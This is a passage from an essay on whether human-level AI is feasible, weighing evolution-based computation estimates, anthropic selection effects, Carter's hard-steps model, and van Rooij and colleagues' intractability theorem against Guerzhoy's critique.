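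In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate of about 10^41 operations in total. This is close to the corrected low figure, which comes to 3 × 10^41 operations over a year. The agreement adds only a little confidence, because both estimates multiply a rough number of animals by a rough amount of computation per brain.

Training runs use far less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and if each did 10^15 useful operations a second for a hundred days, the total would be about 9 × 10^26. Matching a single human brain may take less computation than either run. Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, judged in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough.

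| | Operations in total |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 |
| One brain for 30 years, at Carlsmith's rate | 10^24 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 chips for 100 days | 9 × 10^26 |
| Evolution, Cotra's estimate | 10^41 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, lumped neurons | 3 × 10^41 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom, detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 |

Even the cheapest rerun of evolution would therefore take about a hundred trillion times as much computation as a very large training run.

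Engineers could certainly do better than a faithful rerun of evolution. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and often worked against it, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of its effect was on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had killed their carriers many times before. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. The low estimates of that computation would need to fall by about 14 orders of magnitude, and the highest by about 25.

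The estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. A simple artificial world might be enough, or even better than a realistic one if its designers made it reward abstract reasoning. Giving the animals robot bodies would avoid simulating a world, but they would then have to live in real time, and the experiment might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the brute-force argument succeeds, which leaves the argument from difficulty.

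### A result that every observer would see

Both arguments assume that evolving human intelligence was not extraordinarily difficult. Earth, the only planet anyone has been able to check thoroughly, is not a random sample for testing this assumption. Intelligence did evolve here, but anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved, however unlikely that was. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

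Suppose there are 10^22 planets, and two hypotheses about how easily intelligence evolves each have a prior probability of 50%. Intelligence appears on 1 planet in 10 if it is easy to evolve, and on 1 in 10 billion if it is hard. Someone who treated Earth as a planet picked at random would conclude that the easy hypothesis was now a billion times as likely as the hard one. The selection effect makes that inference doubtful, and philosophers disagree about what should replace it.

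One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is that people should reason as if they were a random member of the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. The other rule adds the self-indication assumption, that a person's own existence counts in favour of hypotheses on which more observers exist. If every civilisation has the same number of members, the two rules give these answers:

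| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before considering Earth | 50% | 50% |
| Expected number of civilisations | 10^21 | 10^12 |
| Share of them that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under self-sampling | 50% | 50% |
| Probability with self-indication added | 99.9999999% | 0.0000001% |

Under self-sampling, the existence of people on Earth is not evidence for either hypothesis, since every civilisation would see the same thing whichever was true. Under self-indication, the odds of the easy hypothesis rise by a factor of a billion, because there would be a billion times as many observers if it were true, and this is the same result as ignoring the selection effect.

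Self-sampling is neutral here only because the universe is so big that some civilisation would almost certainly exist under either hypothesis. If there were only a million planets, the chance of any civilisation would be about 1 in 10,000 under the hard hypothesis, so self-sampling would also favour the easy one, by about 10,000 to 1. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, intelligence evolves on 1 planet in 10^1000, so self-sampling is neutral only if the universe is vastly larger than the part astronomers can see.

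A coin toss shows why neither self-sampling nor self-indication is obviously right. Suppose a fair coin creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, if it lands heads, and a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000, if it lands tails. One of them learns that she is in room 7. Under self-sampling, her chance of being in that room was 1 in 10 if the coin landed heads and 1 in 1,000 if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%. Under self-indication, she should have thought tails a hundred times as likely as heads before seeing her number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Her room number then favors heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is 50%.

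Self-indication strongly supports the evolutionary argument, but it has awkward consequences. If evidence from fossils and genetics made the hard hypothesis a million times as likely as the easy one, a believer in self-indication would still favour the easy one by a thousand to one. Believers must also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they initially gave this any chance of being true. Self-sampling has awkward consequences too. When people apply it to their place in the order of human births, it suggests that humanity will end sooner than they would otherwise expect. Its conclusions can also change with the choice of reference class.

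The self-indication assumption does not favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, either. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and astronomers have found no sign of it elsewhere. If it evolved quickly and everywhere, few observers would live on a planet as old as ours and find no sign of intelligence beyond it.

### Crows, octopuses and other separate cases

People who don't accept self-indication need evidence that the selection effect can't distort, such as traits that evolved outside the human line of descent. For example, human observers would exist whether or not bats had evolved echolocation. If echolocation appears either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second possibility by a hundred.

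The same reasoning applies to clever animals only distantly related to people. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system, whose descendants also include earthworms. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do. They can remember things and signal to one another visually, and some carry coconut shells to hide in. The human line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found wild crows of her species bending twigs, so she may have been adapting a natural habit, but that habit also evolved separately from human toolmaking.

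More recent work supports the view that bird and mammal brains evolved differently. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared developing chicks, mice and geckos and found that similar sensory circuits in birds and mammals came from different parts of the embryonic brain and formed in a different order. This suggests that the two groups did not inherit the finished circuits from their common ancestor.

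So learning, memory and tool use are probably not the extraordinarily difficult part, at least for an animal that already has neurons. Several other steps remain untested:

- **Everything before the common ancestor.** People, crows and octopuses all inherited complex cells and neurons from it, so luck at that stage would be invisible. Shulman and Bostrom write that nervous systems evolved only once. Some biologists now think that comb jellies evolved theirs separately, which would make neurons look easier.
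- **A hidden advantage in that ancestor.** Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were already present. Some obscure feature of early neurons could have played a similar part in intelligence.
- **The last stretch to human ability.** No other living species has it. This may not mean that it is difficult, because the first species to get there could prevent others from following, and people have outlived every other kind of human.
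- **Designs that stop improving.** An octopus brain might work in a way that evolution could never have extended to mathematics, just as nobody could turn a chess program into a doctor by giving it a faster computer.

How much these gaps matter depends on which parts of evolution an engineer has to repeat. If life was unlikely to begin, that would be no obstacle to building AI, since computers don't need cells. If neurons were unlikely to evolve, that would be a small obstacle as long as simple models of them are good enough, and the fruit fly simulation suggests that for some purposes they are. The separate cases provide the least evidence about the last stretch of evolution, which is the part that matters most.

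### How many unlikely steps there can have been

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligence may require several hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If so, evolution completes all of them in time on only a few lucky planets.

On those lucky planets, the steps tend to be spread evenly. Robin Hanson explained this with an analogy to picking locks. Suppose a burglar has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. A lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will both have taken these burglars perhaps a quarter of an hour, because any burglar who spent much longer on either one failed. The time left over will usually be about as long as each hard lock took. If many locks were hard,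 successful burglars would nearly always finish just before the hour ended.

Earth can probably support life for about 5.5 billion years in all, and people appeared with about 1.1 billion left. If there were n hard steps, the proportion of successful planets that finish at least this early is

(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n

This probability is 51% for three hard steps, 21% for seven, about 1% for twenty and 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. When people appeared is therefore compatible with a few hard steps but not with hundreds, which counts against the idea that the whole history of brains was a long series of extremely improbable events.

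The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since people and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. This gives engineers only limited reassurance, because the final hard step produces observers and so would naturally be recent, and a single step can be arbitrarily improbable. Evolutionary dead ends also wouldn't show up in the timings. If most planets quickly evolve a kind of nervous system that can never support human-level thought, the few that avoid this will still have an ordinary-looking history.

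Carter's model may be wrong altogether. In 2025 Daniel Mills and three colleagues argued in *Science Advances* that the pace of evolution depended on the environment, for instance on how long oxygen took to build up in the air. On their account, people appeared roughly when conditions first allowed it, and there may have been no hard steps.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not destroy it. That seems right, although their best evidence concerns abilities that people share with crows.

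### The theorem about learning from human behaviour

A different objection is that no engineer could train a machine to behave like a person in any feasible amount of time, even with unlimited examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they argue that finding it is intractable.

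They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things that people might do in them. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random choice. If a person might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time.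 Van Rooij and colleagues chose this very low standard so that failure to meet it would be more striking.

Their proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve this problem quickly could also solve another problem that is known to be hard. The other problem supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and guarantees that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different.

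Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. It would solve Hirahara's problem as follows:

1. Give the method the examples, as if the inputs were situations and the answers were human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

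Every step is quick, so a fast learning method would provide a fast way to solve an intractable problem. No such method exists unless nearly all experts are wrong about NP-hard problems.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human in casual tests but fail careful ones. They also rule out building a mind in parts, since anyone who could quickly make the parts and join them would have solved the whole problem.

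### Where the proof goes wrong

The reduction is valid, but it does not show that human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, noticed that D is human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The examples that the learning method receives in step 1 above may therefore have nothing to do with anything a person has ever done. A method that learns human behaviour very well could fail on these, just as a child who learns to talk may be unable to break a cipher.

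The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern. Computer scientists had accepted that in broad terms since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy challenges the theorem by applying its proof to tasks that computers can learn. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so "human behaviour" could be replaced by "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. The proof would then imply that learning to do this is intractable too, but Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to do it well in 2012. To rule out the possibility that they were just lucky, Guerzhoy gives an easier example, sorting pictures into dark and bright ones by their average brightness. The same substitution would imply that learning even this is intractable.

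A problem can be hard in general without a particular special case being hard. For example, one well-known NP-hard problem is to decide whether conditions such as "Ann comes or Bob stays home or Carol drives" can all be true together. If no condition has more than two parts, a simple method always solves the problem quickly. Human behaviour may be an easy case or a hard one, depending on its particular structure. It clearly has some structure, since a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess and what people say is mostly grammatical.

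Learners can have biases that suit such structure. The 2012 network looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which works because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out such biases. Guerzhoy admits that nobody has shown that a bias suited to all human behaviour exists or that engineers could find it.

Van Rooij and colleagues' result isn't a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, although they describe it as one. They reason that real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia and more ambitious goals. But they also replaced human behaviour with arbitrary patterns, which made her task harder in another way, possibly much harder.

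One defence, which Guerzhoy attributes to both van Rooij and the paper, is that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour presumably meets that condition if thinking is computation, but so do countless distributions that no human could have produced, including random gibberish and the output of ciphers. Another possible defence is that people can carry out any procedure on paper, ciphers included, so the hard cases are part of human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that if the examples include the person's working, a machine may be able to learn the procedure from it. If they leave out both the working and a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, so a machine's failure to do so would be no reason to call it less intelligent than a person.

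Children are a further problem for the theorem, since they also learn how to behave partly from examples. If the proof applied to human behaviour, it would seem to show that they can't learn this in a lifetime. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children are born with brains suited to the task. That is plausible, but it would mean that the right built-in bias makes the task feasible, and the proof gives no reason why a machine couldn't have one.

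*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's criticism in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind. Van Rooij told Radboud University that researchers can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". That warning doesn't depend on the theorem, because a program could behave exactly like a person without explaining how people think.

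### If the search really were intractable

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, Guerzhoy (2026) starts from the fact that natural selection is a physical process and produced creatures that talk. Suppose that producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process if P ≠ NP, the usual assumption that, roughly, some problems are far harder to solve than their answers are to check. Then either that assumption is false or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks it would be easier to doubt the assumption than to believe the event happened.

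The choice is less clear than Guerzhoy suggests. Under self-sampling, if the universe is large enough for an exponentially unlikely event to happen somewhere, nobody should be surprised by it, because only the people it produced could observe it. He mentions this possibility but gives it little weight. Under self-indication, the event would be almost unbelievable. The dilemma can also be avoided, because intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as its size increases without limit, and evolution had to produce brains of only one size, for one planet. A problem that is intractable in general can still be feasible to solve at that size.

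### What trained models add

Without rerunning evolution, engineers have built systems that can do a wide range of tasks. This took roughly a hundred-trillionth of the lowest estimate of the computation a rerun would need. The estimates were therefore poor guides to how much computation it takes to build capable machines, though they may still be accurate about evolution.

This evidence also avoids the observation selection effect. People would have been here to notice even if neural networks had never got beyond reading handwriting, so the networks' success is informative in a way that human existence is not. It supports the premise that engineers are good at this kind of search, for which Shulman and Bostrom said the evidence would have to come from elsewhere. The success of three companies' models on ARC-AGI-3 resembles the separate evolution of clever birds and octopuses. It has a similar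 weakness, because the companies learn from each other's work and probably all build on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Unlike evolution, the models could learn from text written by people, whose brains had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Their success shows that engineers can make a lot of progress once human intelligence exists to learn from, but it reveals much less about how hard that intelligence was to produce the first time. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, though only in a game with fixed rules. The reliance on human text hardly matters to anyone who only wants to build AGI, since the text is available, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether intelligence is common in the universe.

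The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is sound mathematics about arbitrary patterns, so trained models can't refute it, but they do count against applying it to people. A random string of letters almost never makes a suitable reply to a question, so even a mediocre chatbot beats chance by an enormous margin, and GPT-4.5 often passed for human in short conversations. Van Rooij and colleagues expected such impressive performances and argue that errors multiply as situations become more complex. The best agents do still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But the theorem doesn't specify how complex a situation must be before failures begin, so no one can use it to predict whether a machine will be able to do a nurse's job or a lawyer's.

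A machine also does not have to behave like a person to be generally intelligent. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds only if it does what a person might have done, but OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture only had to be correct.
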